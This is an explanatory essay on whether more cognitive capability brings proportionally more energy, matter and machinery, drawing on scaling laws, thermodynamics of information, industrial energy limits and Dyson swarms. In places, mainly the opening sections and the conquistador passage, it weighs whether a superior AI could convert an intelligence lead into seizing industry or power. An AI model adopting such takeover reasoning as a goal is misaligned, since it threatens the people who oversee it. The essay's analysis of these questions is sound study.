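# Diminishing returns to intelligence: does more cognitive capability bring proportionally more physical resources?

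## What does it mean to say that intelligence has diminishing returns?

In economics, an input has diminishing returns when each additional unit adds less output than the one before, while all other inputs stay the same. Economists call this additional output the input's marginal return. A farmer who hires a second worker for a field may nearly double the harvest, but the twentieth worker adds only a few sacks, because the field has no more land or sunlight than before. The harvest still rises as the marginal return falls, but more slowly.

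Writers on artificial intelligence apply the same idea to minds. Suppose a machine can solve problems far better than any person. The question is how much more energy, matter and machinery it could bring under its control than a human who starts from the same position. If it could gain far more, a small lead in intelligence could become a large lead in physical power, and AI might quickly remake industry or take it over. If it could gain only a little more, then past some point extra intelligence is mostly wasted, and whoever already owns the mines and power stations stays ahead.

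In this dispute, capability means how well a system solves cognitive problems across many domains. Usable resources are the energy, matter and machinery that an agent can direct to its goals, which is far less than what exists. For example, sunlight in the Sahara can't power a smelter until someone builds the solar panels and cables.

### Three conversions that people run together

The claim that intelligence has diminishing returns can be about converting computing power into capability, capability into usable resources, or resources into progress towards a goal. The dispute over physical power is about the second conversion. Evidence about the other two does not settle that dispute, though people often cite it as if it did.

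Researchers know most about how capability grows with computing power. Developers of language models track loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls with computing power roughly along a power law. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives the law as L(C) ≈ E + K·C^(−κ), where C is computing power, E is a floor that no amount of computing removes, and K and κ are constants. If κ were 0.05, halving the gap between the present loss and the floor would take 2^20, or about a million, times the computing power. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that returns shrink so much that even companies whose models grow exponentially faster than their rivals' will end up with little advantage in capability. Brains may behave similarly. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* quotes a view that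 "a law of diminishing returns" very likely applies to adding brain cells.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), leaves open whether more computing power brings diminishing returns in capability. It estimates that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, capability would grow only linearly if each further step requires exponentially more computing power, but exponentially if it rises in proportion to computing power.

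None of this determines how much a given gain in capability achieves in the world. A model that costs a thousand times more to train and reasons only a little better might still be the first to find a cheaper way to refine silicon. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* relies partly on this possibility to argue that diminishing returns to computing do not imply weak AI, because small advantages in intelligence can have nonlinear returns.

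Conversely, capability could increase greatly while resources barely increase. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning ability has diminishing returns in real-world domains, because many practical tasks contain uncertainty that no reasoner can remove, and because new knowledge requires people with instruments and robots as well as thought. The same paper also predicts that further training on human knowledge will yield less and less, but that is a separate claim about computing power and capability, which could be false even if the rest is true. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument about social power, that a president is powerful because millions of people accept the authority of the office and that his intelligence has little to do with it.

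How much an agent gains from extra resources is a separate question, and the answer depends on its goals. Someone who wants one warm house gains little from a second furnace, whereas someone who wants as much gold as possible gains from every bar. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states a limited formal result: if new resources only add options, and leave the old options available at the same value and cost, then the best expected outcome cannot get worse. This does not mean that the outcome improves, and real resources cost something to obtain and hold. Whether an AI would seek them anyway is a separate argument.

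### What "proportionally" means

In a simple model, usable resources R grow as a power of capability I, so that R = k·I^a, where k and a are constants. A tenfold gain in capability then brings 10 times the resources if a = 1, about 3.2 times if a = 0.5, and about 1.3 times if a = 0.1. Returns diminish whenever a is below 1, because the marginal return, which is the slope of the curve, k·a·I^(a−1), then falls as capability grows. Doubling resources takes four times the capability at a = 0.5 and about a thousand times at a = 0.1. Even at a = 0.1, resources keep growing without limit as capability grows, so diminishing returns do not imply a physical ceiling.

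The conversions also feed into one another, so treating them as one is misleading. If capability grows as computing power to the power b, and resources grow as capability to the power a, then resources grow as computing power to the power a × b. With b = 0.1 and a = 3, each gain in capability brings more than proportional resources, but ten times the computing power brings only about twice the resources. Two people can therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about diminishing returns if one measures against computing power and the other against capability.

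All this assumes a numerical measure of capability, and there is no agreed one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, has the same problem when modelling AI research, where the level of technology "has no natural units". The choice of scale can determine whether returns look diminishing. If a system that gets 1% of the steps in a task wrong improves until it gets 0.1% wrong, its accuracy rises only from 99% to 99.9%. But if the errors are independent, the longest chain of steps it can finish without a mistake nine times out of ten grows from about 10 to about 105. If the improved system brings in twice the resources, returns look enormous on the accuracy scale but diminishing on the chain-length scale, with a at about 0.3.

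Measurements of AI show the same split. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Tadepalli cites a doubling of this length every four to seven months. Loss, however, falls more and more slowly as computing power increases. For their notion of superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues draw on a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives more weight to simpler ones. The score can't be computed, and even if it could, it isn't obvious how doubling it would relate to physical resources such as electric power.

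So "proportionally more" has no meaning until someone specifies a scale for capability. Some questions, though, have the same answer on any scale, such as how much more the best possible mind would get than a human in the same position. If the answer is "a tenth more", there is little left to gain by being smarter. One can also leave capability out and relate two quantities that have units, such as researcher-years in and kilowatt-hours out. Tadepalli does something like this for AI research, by asking how many times the supply of automated research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

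### Better minds, faster minds, more minds

The phrase "more intelligence" is also ambiguous. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, lists "larger brains, faster brains, or better mind designs" as things that investment in thinking could produce. AI can also be copied. A faster mind thinks the same thoughts in less time, and many copies can think them in parallel. A better mind has thoughts that the original would not have reached. Quality has no obvious unit, unlike speed and the number of copies.

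Economic models of research commonly add up all researchers into one stock of effort, which treats the number of researchers and their ability as interchangeable. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work that each unit of computing does on those tasks. The tasks are complements, meaning that abundance in one cannot fully make up for a shortage in another. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then unlimited computing can raise research output to at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what humans manage alone. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The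 limit is about six times the human output at α = 0.5 and about 370 times at α = 0.9. In this model, running more copies of an AI brings research output closer to the limit, but the limit rises only if AI can do a larger share of the tasks.

Genewein and colleagues agree that running more instances of a system "would not increase an individual model's intelligence". They add that the extra instances might still be enough to staff large organisations that are collectively much more capable than any member.

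Returns to the speed of thinking could run out while returns to its quality continue. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that transistors switch billions of times a second while neurons fire at most about a hundred times. Even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person. But the crops it wanted to test would grow no faster. A better mind might need fewer field trials, while one that was only faster would need just as many.

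### Optimisation power

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring a mind by its effects rather than by human tests. He ranks every possible state of some part of the world by the agent's preferences, then calculates the fraction of states at least as good as the one the agent brought about. This fraction is the chance of doing as well by accident, and the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal is the agent's optimisation power in bits. Opening a padlock with 10,000 settings, only one of which works, takes about 13 bits, and hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20. Yudkowsky's own example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the possible arrangements of its atoms is a car, so its designers hit a very small target, even though better cars are possible.

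Bits measure how hard an outcome is to find by chance, not how much it is worth. A forum post, *How to measure optimisation power*, therefore argues that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, "is not one to fear". If the world is mostly like that, capability can rise indefinitely on this scale and bring almost no additional resources.

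In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also let people bring about unlikely things. A reader of *Optimization* had made a similar point, saying that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but probably only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky answered by defining intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. Evolution produced the butterfly, which no engineer can yet build, but it has low intelligence by this definition because it needed a global ecosystem and billions of years.

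An agent can therefore gain optimisation power either by becoming more intelligent or by acquiring more resources. A firm that buys a second factory has more influence over the world but is no more intelligent. Judging capability by results alone counts the effect of resources as intelligence, which makes the return on capability look larger than it is. A fair comparison gives two agents of different intelligence the same resources.

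Division is a crude way to make that comparison. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded to Hanson that dividing by total resources was "handwaving". One mind might reach 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios match, but the second mind is probably the better design. Hanson preferred to use a production function, which gives output on a task as a function of the system's inputs and features, and its partial derivatives, which are the marginal returns. Yudkowsky replied that information does not come in interchangeable units (two copies of a file are about as useful as one) and that minds may allow only a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Hanson's framework seems the better fit for physical resources, since one joule or tonne of steel is interchangeable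 with another and only the capability term lacks a unit.

### Free energy

An agent has to use free energy to do anything with matter. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work because the system is out of equilibrium with its surroundings. Some writers call this usable disequilibrium "negentropy". For example, a tiny engine could run on the temperature difference between a mug of hot tea and a cold kitchen. Once the tea has cooled to room temperature, all the energy is still there, spread through the air and the walls, but no engine in the kitchen can use it.

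Optimisation draws on the same supply, because steering the world into a preferred state always adds some entropy elsewhere. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that forces a switch from an unknown position into the right one. The second law of thermodynamics then requires the agent to dump one bit of entropy somewhere else, for example as a photon of waste heat.

### The hatchet and the unbuilt machines

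A sceptical contributor to an online forum on AI argued that someone in the woods with only a hatchet can do only so many things, even with "infinite intelligence". The argument assumes that there is no new physics and that agents survive by arranging matter and collecting free energy. If a human engineer needed a thousand years to design a good mechanism for arranging matter, a digital copy running a million times faster would need about nine hours. The contributor thought that good mechanisms lie within a percentage point or so of the best that physics allows. If such engineers already occupied the matter within easy reach, a far more intelligent newcomer would find little to improve and little matter left to take. The contributor also admitted that a human is badly placed to say what such a newcomer could do.

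The argument depends mostly on the premise about the percentage point, and the picture supports that premise less than it seems to. People with hatchets did eventually build steelworks, though it took them thousands of years and many intermediate tools. This suggests that a lack of tools limits how fast a clever agent can gain resources, but it is much weaker evidence about how much the agent can gain in the end.

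The opposing view is that human minds and tools are both far from the limits of what is possible. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* holds that machines could approach physical limits that brains do not, and that "even small intellectual advantages can translate into large practical advantages", with the Spanish conquistadors as the example. Yudkowsky points out that a tiny fraction of possible car designs would be faster, safer and more fuel-efficient than the Corolla, which is therefore optimised but not optimal. But the gap between a brain and the best possible computer is a gap in capability, and it takes an example like the conquistadors to connect capability to resources. The conquistadors brought steel, horses and smallpox as well as plans, so their success does not isolate the effect of intelligence.

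Even a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", as Genewein and colleagues put it, and they add that it is hard to tell from the known limits whether any particular feat is possible. The two camps disagree about how far present human practice falls short of those limits, and how much of the gap better thinking can close without waiting for better tools.

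## How much energy is a bit of information worth?

Thinking gives an agent information, and physicists can calculate how much energy that information is worth. The unit of information is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An agent gets almost no energy from using a bit as fuel, but a bit that tells it where to find fuel, or how to burn it, can be worth an enormous amount.

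### The Szilard engine

In the nineteenth century the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny creature that watches the molecules of a gas and works a door between two chambers. The creature lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, making one chamber hot and the other cold, and an engine can run on the difference. This seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, since the gas began at a single temperature and nobody did work on it. *Maxwell's Demon, Szilard Engine and Landauer Principle* (Pal and Jayannavar, 2019) traces how Leo Szilard and Rolf Landauer developed this puzzle into a theory that treats information as physical.

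Szilard reduced the gas to a single molecule. His engine runs in a cycle of four steps:

1. A box at room temperature holds one molecule. The agent slides a partition into the middle of the box.
2. The agent looks to see which half the molecule is in. Left and right are equally likely, so the agent learns one bit.
3. The agent ties a small weight to the partition so that the weight rises when the partition moves towards the empty half. The molecule keeps hitting the partition and pushes it to the far wall, while heat from the room replaces the energy that the molecule spends.
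4. The agent takes the partition out. The molecule has the whole box again, and the cycle can restart.

A single molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The work is the integral of this pressure as the gas expands from half the box to the whole box, ∫(kT/V)dV from V/2 to V, which equals kT ln 2, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. The agent gets that much only if the partition moves slowly and without friction. An agent that guessed the molecule's side instead of measuring it would tie the weight to the wrong side half the time and gain nothing on average. According to *Thermodynamics of Information* (2023), most studies of information and heat start from this engine because both quantities have exact values in it. One measurement with two equally likely outcomes lowers the entropy of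 the gas by k ln 2.

At the end of the cycle, the box is back in its original state and heat from the room has raised the weight, but the agent's memory now holds a record, "left" or "right". The agent can't repeat the cycle indefinitely without erasing old records, and Landauer argued in 1961 that erasure requires energy. Erasure takes a memory that might be in either of two states and forces it into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which means at least kT ln 2 of heat. The agent has to supply this energy, which is at least as much as the molecule delivered, so the full cycle yields no net work even if every part is perfect.

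An agent with plenty of blank memory can put off using energy to erase it until the memory is full. Blank memory therefore acts as a very weak battery. A gigabyte (eight billion bits) yields about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules at room temperature, enough to lift a grain of rice by roughly a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. *Can Turing machine be curious about its Turing test results?* (2016) gives a matching figure of 24 × 10⁻⁹ joules for a terabyte. Powering a one-watt lamp this way would take about 44 billion gigabytes of blank memory every second. Neil Lawrence, who works on machine learning at the University of Cambridge, similarly argues in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) that using information to make engines more efficient, on the scale of ordinary machines, would mean burning "an internet's worth of data each second". He adds that the effect clearly matters in biochemistry, where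 the energies are also tiny.

### How much control an observation can add

Few agents want to lift weights with single molecules. But anything that controls a system has to do what Szilard's agent does, which is to narrow the range of states that the system might be in. A thermostat does this to a room that could otherwise be anywhere between 10 and 30 degrees. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how far observation can help:

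ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C)

X is the state of the system before the agent acts, and C is the action that the agent chooses. The entropy H measures uncertainty about the state in bits, so eight equally likely states have an entropy of three bits. ΔH is the entropy before the action minus the entropy after it. I(X;C) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero for an agent that acts without observing the system.

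ΔH_blind is the largest reduction in uncertainty that an agent can achieve without observing the system. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd take this maximum over every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one, because an observation leaves the agent with a different, usually narrower, range of possible states, and an action may work better on that range than on the original one. Each bit of information the agent has about the system can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what blind action could remove.

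The paper's example is a switch that is at 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its entropy is one bit. The agent can either flip the switch or leave it alone. An agent that can't see the switch can't reduce its entropy, because both positions remain equally likely whether or not the agent flips it, so ΔH_blind is 0. An agent that can see the switch flips it only when it is at 1. The switch then always ends at 0, so the agent has used one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. If the agent's sensor is wrong one time in ten, the agent has only about 0.53 bits of information about the switch. It leaves the switch at 1 one time in ten, so the final entropy is about 0.47 bits, and the entropy removed again equals the information the agent had.

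If the agent also has a spring that forces the switch to 0 from either position, it doesn't need to look at the switch, because ΔH_blind is one bit. But as with the switch in Yudkowsky's example, the bit of entropy that the switch loses has to go somewhere else, in this case as at least kT ln 2 of heat.

This limit doesn't imply diminishing returns, because the thousandth bit can remove as much uncertainty as the first, as long as some uncertainty is left. But it restricts what an agent can achieve by thought alone, because reasoning can't give the agent more information about a system's present state than its observations and earlier knowledge contain. A more capable agent can waste less of that information, but an agent that wastes none can improve only with better sensors or better actions.

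### A password worth a million bits

An agent's influence on the world can grow by more than one bit for each bit it observes. A contributor to an online forum on AI alignment conjectured roughly the opposite, then posted a counterexample. In it, a channel can carry a million-bit message but is protected by a random 50-bit password. The agent submits a password and a message, and the other end receives the message if the password is right and only zeros if it is wrong. Observing the 50 bits of the password therefore gives the agent control over a million bits of output.

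An agent that has to guess the password succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through per attempt. An agent that has seen the password gets all million bits through, so fifty bits of observation have added a million bits of influence.

The theorem still holds, because the forum contributor was measuring something else. Touchette and Lloyd measure how certain the final state is, regardless of which state it is. By that measure the agent without the password does almost perfectly, because whatever it types, the output is almost certainly a string of zeros. The forum question was about how many different outcomes an agent can produce on demand. If the agent is given a random goal, the measure is how much an onlooker could learn about that goal from the outcome. The password makes the output no more certain, but it lets the agent choose which of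 2^1,000,000 messages appears. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient.

The forum's measure is more relevant to physical resources, because a person who wants a warm house needs it to be warm, and a temperature of minus ten doesn't meet that need even if it is perfectly predictable.

Another contributor to the forum worked out a reasonable objection using a toy world made of a single tape of bits. The password is powerful only because the lock already exists and the agent knows how it works. Knowing the toy world's rules, written out in full, takes more bits than the agent gains in influence. But if the rules are regular, a short description can cover many cases. For example, "Swap these two blocks" takes hardly more bits for blocks of a million than for blocks of ten. The laws of nature are regular in this way, so an agent can learn them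 once and use them everywhere, although it can't choose which locks exist in nature.

### Energy that is already there

Nature does contain stores of free energy that only the right action releases. Hartle, Wolpert and colleagues (2024), in *Work extraction with feedback control using limited resources*, give an equation that covers both these stores and Szilard's engine. The average work W that an agent can extract from a source is

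W = kT·I + ΔF − kT·S

where I is the information that the agent's measurement provides (one bit counts as ln 2), ΔF is the free energy that the source already had, and S is the entropy that the agent produces when its methods don't fit the source. Erasing the measurement afterwards costs at least kT·I, which cancels the first term. What remains is the free energy that was there from the start, minus the waste. In Szilard's engine the molecule starts in equilibrium with the room, so ΔF is zero and nothing remains.

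Hartle and colleagues illustrate the other extreme with a cheeseburger hidden in one of two boxes. Someone who may open only one box finds the burger half the time. Being told which box it is in, which is one bit of information, doubles the average meal. For a burger of about 300 food calories, that gain is around 10²⁶ times kT ln 2.

The bit is so valuable because the eater can grab only once. An ideal machine that could work on both boxes together could extract the full free energy without any information. Knowing the right box would add only kT ln 2, which the machine would then have to give back. So information is worth most to agents that, like people and real machines, can take only a few clumsy actions.

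Having few possible actions also limits how much information an agent can use. Hartle and colleagues found that, with the best-designed set of methods, the waste equals the information the agent has gathered that isn't reflected in its choice of method. An agent with eight methods can express at most three bits in each choice, however much it has measured. This makes the forum argument about a genius in the woods with only a hatchet more precise. With a fixed set of tools, knowing more can stop bringing any return until the agent makes a new tool.

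A simplified mining example shows how large the gains can be. The Earth's land surface is about 15 billion hectares, so 34 bits are enough to identify any one hectare. As fuel for a perfect Szilard engine, 34 bits yield about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The same 34 bits could instead identify a hectare that holds a rich body of uranium ore. Each kilogram of uranium mined there contains about seven grams of uranium-235, and fission of those seven grams releases about 6 × 10¹¹ joules.

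Finding the 34 bits is much harder than writing them down. A prospector who drills hectares at random needs over seven billion holes on average, because each empty hole rules out only one hectare. One who could always ask a question that halves the remaining area would need 34 answers. A better mind could therefore gain a great deal by choosing better questions, but the gain stops at 34, since no prospector can locate an arbitrary hectare with fewer yes-or-no answers. Real surveys are also expensive and often ambiguous, and the prospector still needs a mine and a reactor before any of the energy is usable.

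Choosing a catalyst takes even fewer bits. Hydrogen and oxygen can stay mixed at room temperature for years without reacting noticeably, but a little platinum sets the reaction off. Picking platinum out of about a hundred elements takes seven bits, and the reaction then releases about 240,000 joules of free energy for every two grams of hydrogen. The platinum adds none of this energy and only speeds up a reaction that would eventually have happened anyway.

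These seven bits also stay useful for longer than Szilard's bit. The agent has to measure which side the molecule is on every cycle, because the molecule moves. Once someone learns that platinum works, they can use that knowledge every time, and anyone can copy it. Extra intelligence could plausibly bring in large amounts of energy through discoveries like this, though each store of fuel still runs out, and there is little left to improve once someone has found the best catalyst for a reaction.

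### Superintelligence and perpetual motion

Lawrence draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same physics. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, a blog post of November 2025, he imagines the car makers of 1925 competing to build a car that needs no fuel, and suggests that investors in superintelligence are making a similar mistake. He writes that the promise of superintelligence is "just as silly as the promise of perpetual motion", though in a footnote he limits this claim to a "superintelligence singularity". His argument starts from Maxwell's demon. For the second law to hold, there must be some relationship between the demon's decisions and thermodynamic entropy, and Lawrence hopes that a similar relationship limits intelligence in general.

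To look for it, he built a mathematical model of a system that no outside observer can get information from, and published it as *The Inaccessible Game* (2025). He reports that a principle equivalent to Landauer's follows from the model. He also warns that he has probably made mistakes in it and that the work is still far from its goal.

Lawrence (2026) made the strongest version of the claim in a talk in March, *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, which lists four limits that he thinks superintelligence would violate. Memory is finite, computation uses energy, no process is perfectly efficient, and the Fisher information in a set of data limits how precisely anyone can learn from it. The last limit does bring diminishing returns, because halving the error of the best estimate usually takes four times as many independent measurements of equal quality. But all four limits also apply to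 human brains. They rule out only an infinitely fast or perfectly efficient mind, so a machine could be far more capable than a brain without violating any of them.

Lawrence's own figures suggest that there is plenty of room to compute more efficiently than the brain does. At his low estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10¹⁵ operations a second, he calculates that Landauer's limit for a year of computing is about 100 joules. The brain uses about 6 × 10⁸ joules a year, roughly six million times as much. At the top of his range, 10¹⁸ operations a second, the ratio is still about six thousand. He points out that a real machine could not reach the limit, because it also has to use energy to collect and move data. Even so, the comparison gives no reason to place the ceiling near human level.

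His later statements are more cautious. In *Information and Intelligence*, slides for an October 2026 talk, Lawrence (2026) asks whether superintelligence is impossible for the same reason as perpetual motion, and he no longer lists the four violations. In January he had written in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* that proving the laws, data or computing needed for perfect prediction to be irreducible might yield an impossibility theorem for "demon-like intelligences", but that he did not know whether it would. Such a theorem would rule out a mind that predicts everything, which would be far more capable than one that outperforms people.

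The comparison with perpetual motion holds for information as a source of work. Landauer's limit means that no agent, however intelligent, can run on knowledge alone, and the energy in a gigabyte would be negligible even without that limit. But predictions that a superintelligence would gain vast resources don't require it to run on knowledge. Cars in 1925 also needed fuel, but over the following decades geologists found far more oil and engineers designed engines that got more work out of each litre. Whether a superintelligence could do the same on a larger scale depends on how much unused free energy is within reach and how much energy present machines waste, neither of which the second law alone determines.

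## How much energy and matter is left to gain?

An agent can gain usable resources by wasting less of what it has or by collecting more. Collecting more offers far more room for improvement. The best iron and aluminium plants could at most halve their energy use, whereas human power use could grow about 20 trillion times before it matched the Sun's output.

### How much waste is left to remove

Every transformation of matter has a thermodynamic floor, the least energy with which it can be done. Iron ore, for example, is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes a minimum amount of energy however clever the method. Chemists can calculate this floor from standard tables.

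An analysis posted on an online forum in June 2026 compared the energy that industry uses to make 123 materials with the theoretical minimum for each. Most of these minimums are between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram (burning a kilogram of coal releases about 25 megajoules). The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Getting closer to the minimum usually takes more equipment to recover heat and control the reaction, which makes the plant more expensive to build.

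For some materials, the gap between the energy used in production and the theoretical minimum is much larger. Copper's minimum is below zero, because oxidising the sulphur in its usual ore releases more energy than freeing the metal takes. Producing a kilogram of copper still takes about 37 megajoules, largely because miners crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Titanium production also uses far more energy than the minimum, but every attempt to replace the present process has failed.

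Heat engines have the longest record of improvement. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned about 0.5% of the energy in its coal into useful work. James Watt's engines reached 2 or 3% later that century, and the best pumping engines in Cornwall passed 10% by the 1840s. Today's best gas-fired power stations, which use the exhaust of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, reach about 64%. Efficiency has therefore doubled seven times in three centuries, and an eighth doubling would take it above 100%. The limit is lower than 100%, because even an ideal engine that takes in heat at temperature T_hot and releases it at T_cold turns only a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of that heat into work. With gas at 1,900 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, this fraction is 84%, or 1.3 times what the best stations achieve.

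Solar panels have a little more room to improve. A cell made from one light-absorbing material can convert at most about a third of ordinary sunlight, because low-energy photons pass through it and high-energy ones lose their extra energy as heat. Stacking two materials raises the limit to about 46%, and an unlimited stack under concentrated sunlight could reach about 87%. Good panels now convert almost 25%, so perfect ones would yield about three and a half times as much. Perfect panels powering a perfect smelter would produce about seven times as much aluminium per hectare as today's equipment. That would be a large gain for a business, but it is less than three doublings and could be made only once.

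These floors set the minimum energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminium, but the same job can sometimes be done with less material. The forum analysis describes a hypothetical solar panel made of plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, a hundredth as much as a glass panel. Making a square metre of film would take about 4 megajoules with present processes and 1.2 megajoules at the floor, compared with 1,000 or more for a present panel. The film would last only a year, but replacing it every year for 25 years would still use about a tenth of the energy needed to make one glass panel that lasts that long. Nobody has built such a film at scale, and it might fail outdoors. If it works, most of the saving would come from using less material, which the floors do not limit.

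### How much sunlight and ore the Earth has

People use about 18 terawatts (trillion watts) of power. The forum analysis estimates that solar panels on all the world's land would deliver about 6,000 terawatts, over 300 times as much. It assumes an average of 40 watts per square metre after allowing for night, dust and losses. This is an upper limit, since nobody would cover every farm and forest.

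Some elements would run short well before then. The table uses the analysis's figures for a complete system of panels, cables and batteries. Reserves are deposits that miners could profitably work today, and resources also include deposits they might work later. The last column divides reserves by the amount of the element needed per terawatt.

| Element | Needed for 6,000 terawatts (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Resources (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out (terawatts) |
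|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 18 | at most 0.19 | no figure | 60 |
| Iodine | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 | 70 |
| Tin | 74 | 6 | no figure | 490 |
| Nickel | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 | 540 |
| Copper | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Lead | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Iron | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 | 3,200 |

Better designs could ease many of these shortages. Engineers could extract iodine from seawater, and they can probably make the panels without caesium. Copper is harder to avoid entirely, but ordinary rock contains about 60 grams per tonne. Getting a tonne of copper from it would mean crushing about 17,000 tonnes of rock and would take roughly a thousand megajoules per kilogram of metal. The minimum energy needed to separate copper from rock at that concentration, ignoring chemical bonds, is only about half a megajoule per kilogram. Plant roots already draw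 metals out of soil without crushing it. Better thinking might therefore save much more energy in extracting scattered metals than in smelting iron, although nobody knows how much of this gap a real process could close.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that people get from fuel ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when growing energy use would heat the surface to the boiling point of water, a threshold they call the Kelvin limit. If energy use grows at a rate r, the time to the limit is t = k/r, where

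k = ln[(P/D)·((T₂/T₀)⁴ − 1)]

P is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, D is current human energy use, T₂ is 373 kelvin and T₀ is the current temperature. The formula uses fourth powers because a body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Nachtrieb and Smith get k = 10, which means a thousand years at 1% growth but only 67 years at 15%.

The 15% is the recent growth rate of data centres' power use, but the calculation applies it to all human energy use from the first year. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If only their power use grew that fast, reaching the limit would take about 107 years. The calculation also sets T₀ to 255 kelvin, the temperature of the Earth as seen from space. Using the average surface temperature of about 288 kelvin instead gives k = 9.3 and a time of 62 years. Neither correction changes the result much, because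 the time depends on a logarithm.

The choice of boiling as the threshold matters more. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out that 67 years is an upper bound, because the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 373 kelvin. A limit based on climate is more useful. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps just under four watts per square metre, which climate scientists' central estimate says eventually warms the surface by about three degrees. At that ratio, warming the planet by one degree takes about 650 terawatts of new heat. That is about 36 times present human power use, or roughly five doublings.

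On Earth, an intelligence that perfected fusion would have a problem with heat long before it ran short of fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, to release 15.8 trillion exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). At 650 terawatts, this would last over 700 million years.

Solar power mostly avoids this ceiling. Zhu and Zhu (2026) note in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that solar and wind power only redirect heat that the planet already receives, whereas fossil and nuclear fuels add to it. However, a dark solar panel on pale sand does add some heat, because it absorbs light that the sand would have reflected.

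*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that fundamental physical limits are "very unlikely" to prevent AI from causing explosive economic growth this century, because the economy is too far from them. That seems right for the limits it lists, such as the speed of light and Landauer's limit on computing. The limit set by waste heat is much closer. If industry ran on fusion and its power use doubled every year, it would warm the planet by a degree within about five years, plus the time the oceans take to heat up. Economic output could still grow if each joule produced more value, or if industry moved off the planet.

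### The Sun and other galaxies

The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 2 × 10¹³ times what people use, and less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how to collect much of the rest with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of mirrors and power plants in orbit around the Sun, built from the planet Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, which is equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, and mirrors could be much thinner.

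Taking Mercury apart would require at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules to overcome its gravity. A finished swarm of solar collectors that turned a third of the sunlight into useful power would collect that much in about four hours. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that people could do this with automated factories and no new physics. If so, minds near the human level could reach this supply as well as a superintelligence could, and extra intelligence would mostly determine who gets there first.

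They then consider probes that would carry a 30-gram machine to another galaxy, where it would build copies of itself from local material. A launcher near the Sun supplies the initial speed, but each probe must carry enough fuel to stop. The table gives the number of galaxies probes could reach at each launch speed, and the mass a probe would need at launch with each kind of rocket.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket |
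|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 31 tonnes | 20 kg | 0.08 kg |
| 80% | 762 million | 32 million tonnes | 14 tonnes | 0.2 kg |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ tonnes | 1.3 billion tonnes | 3.2 kg |

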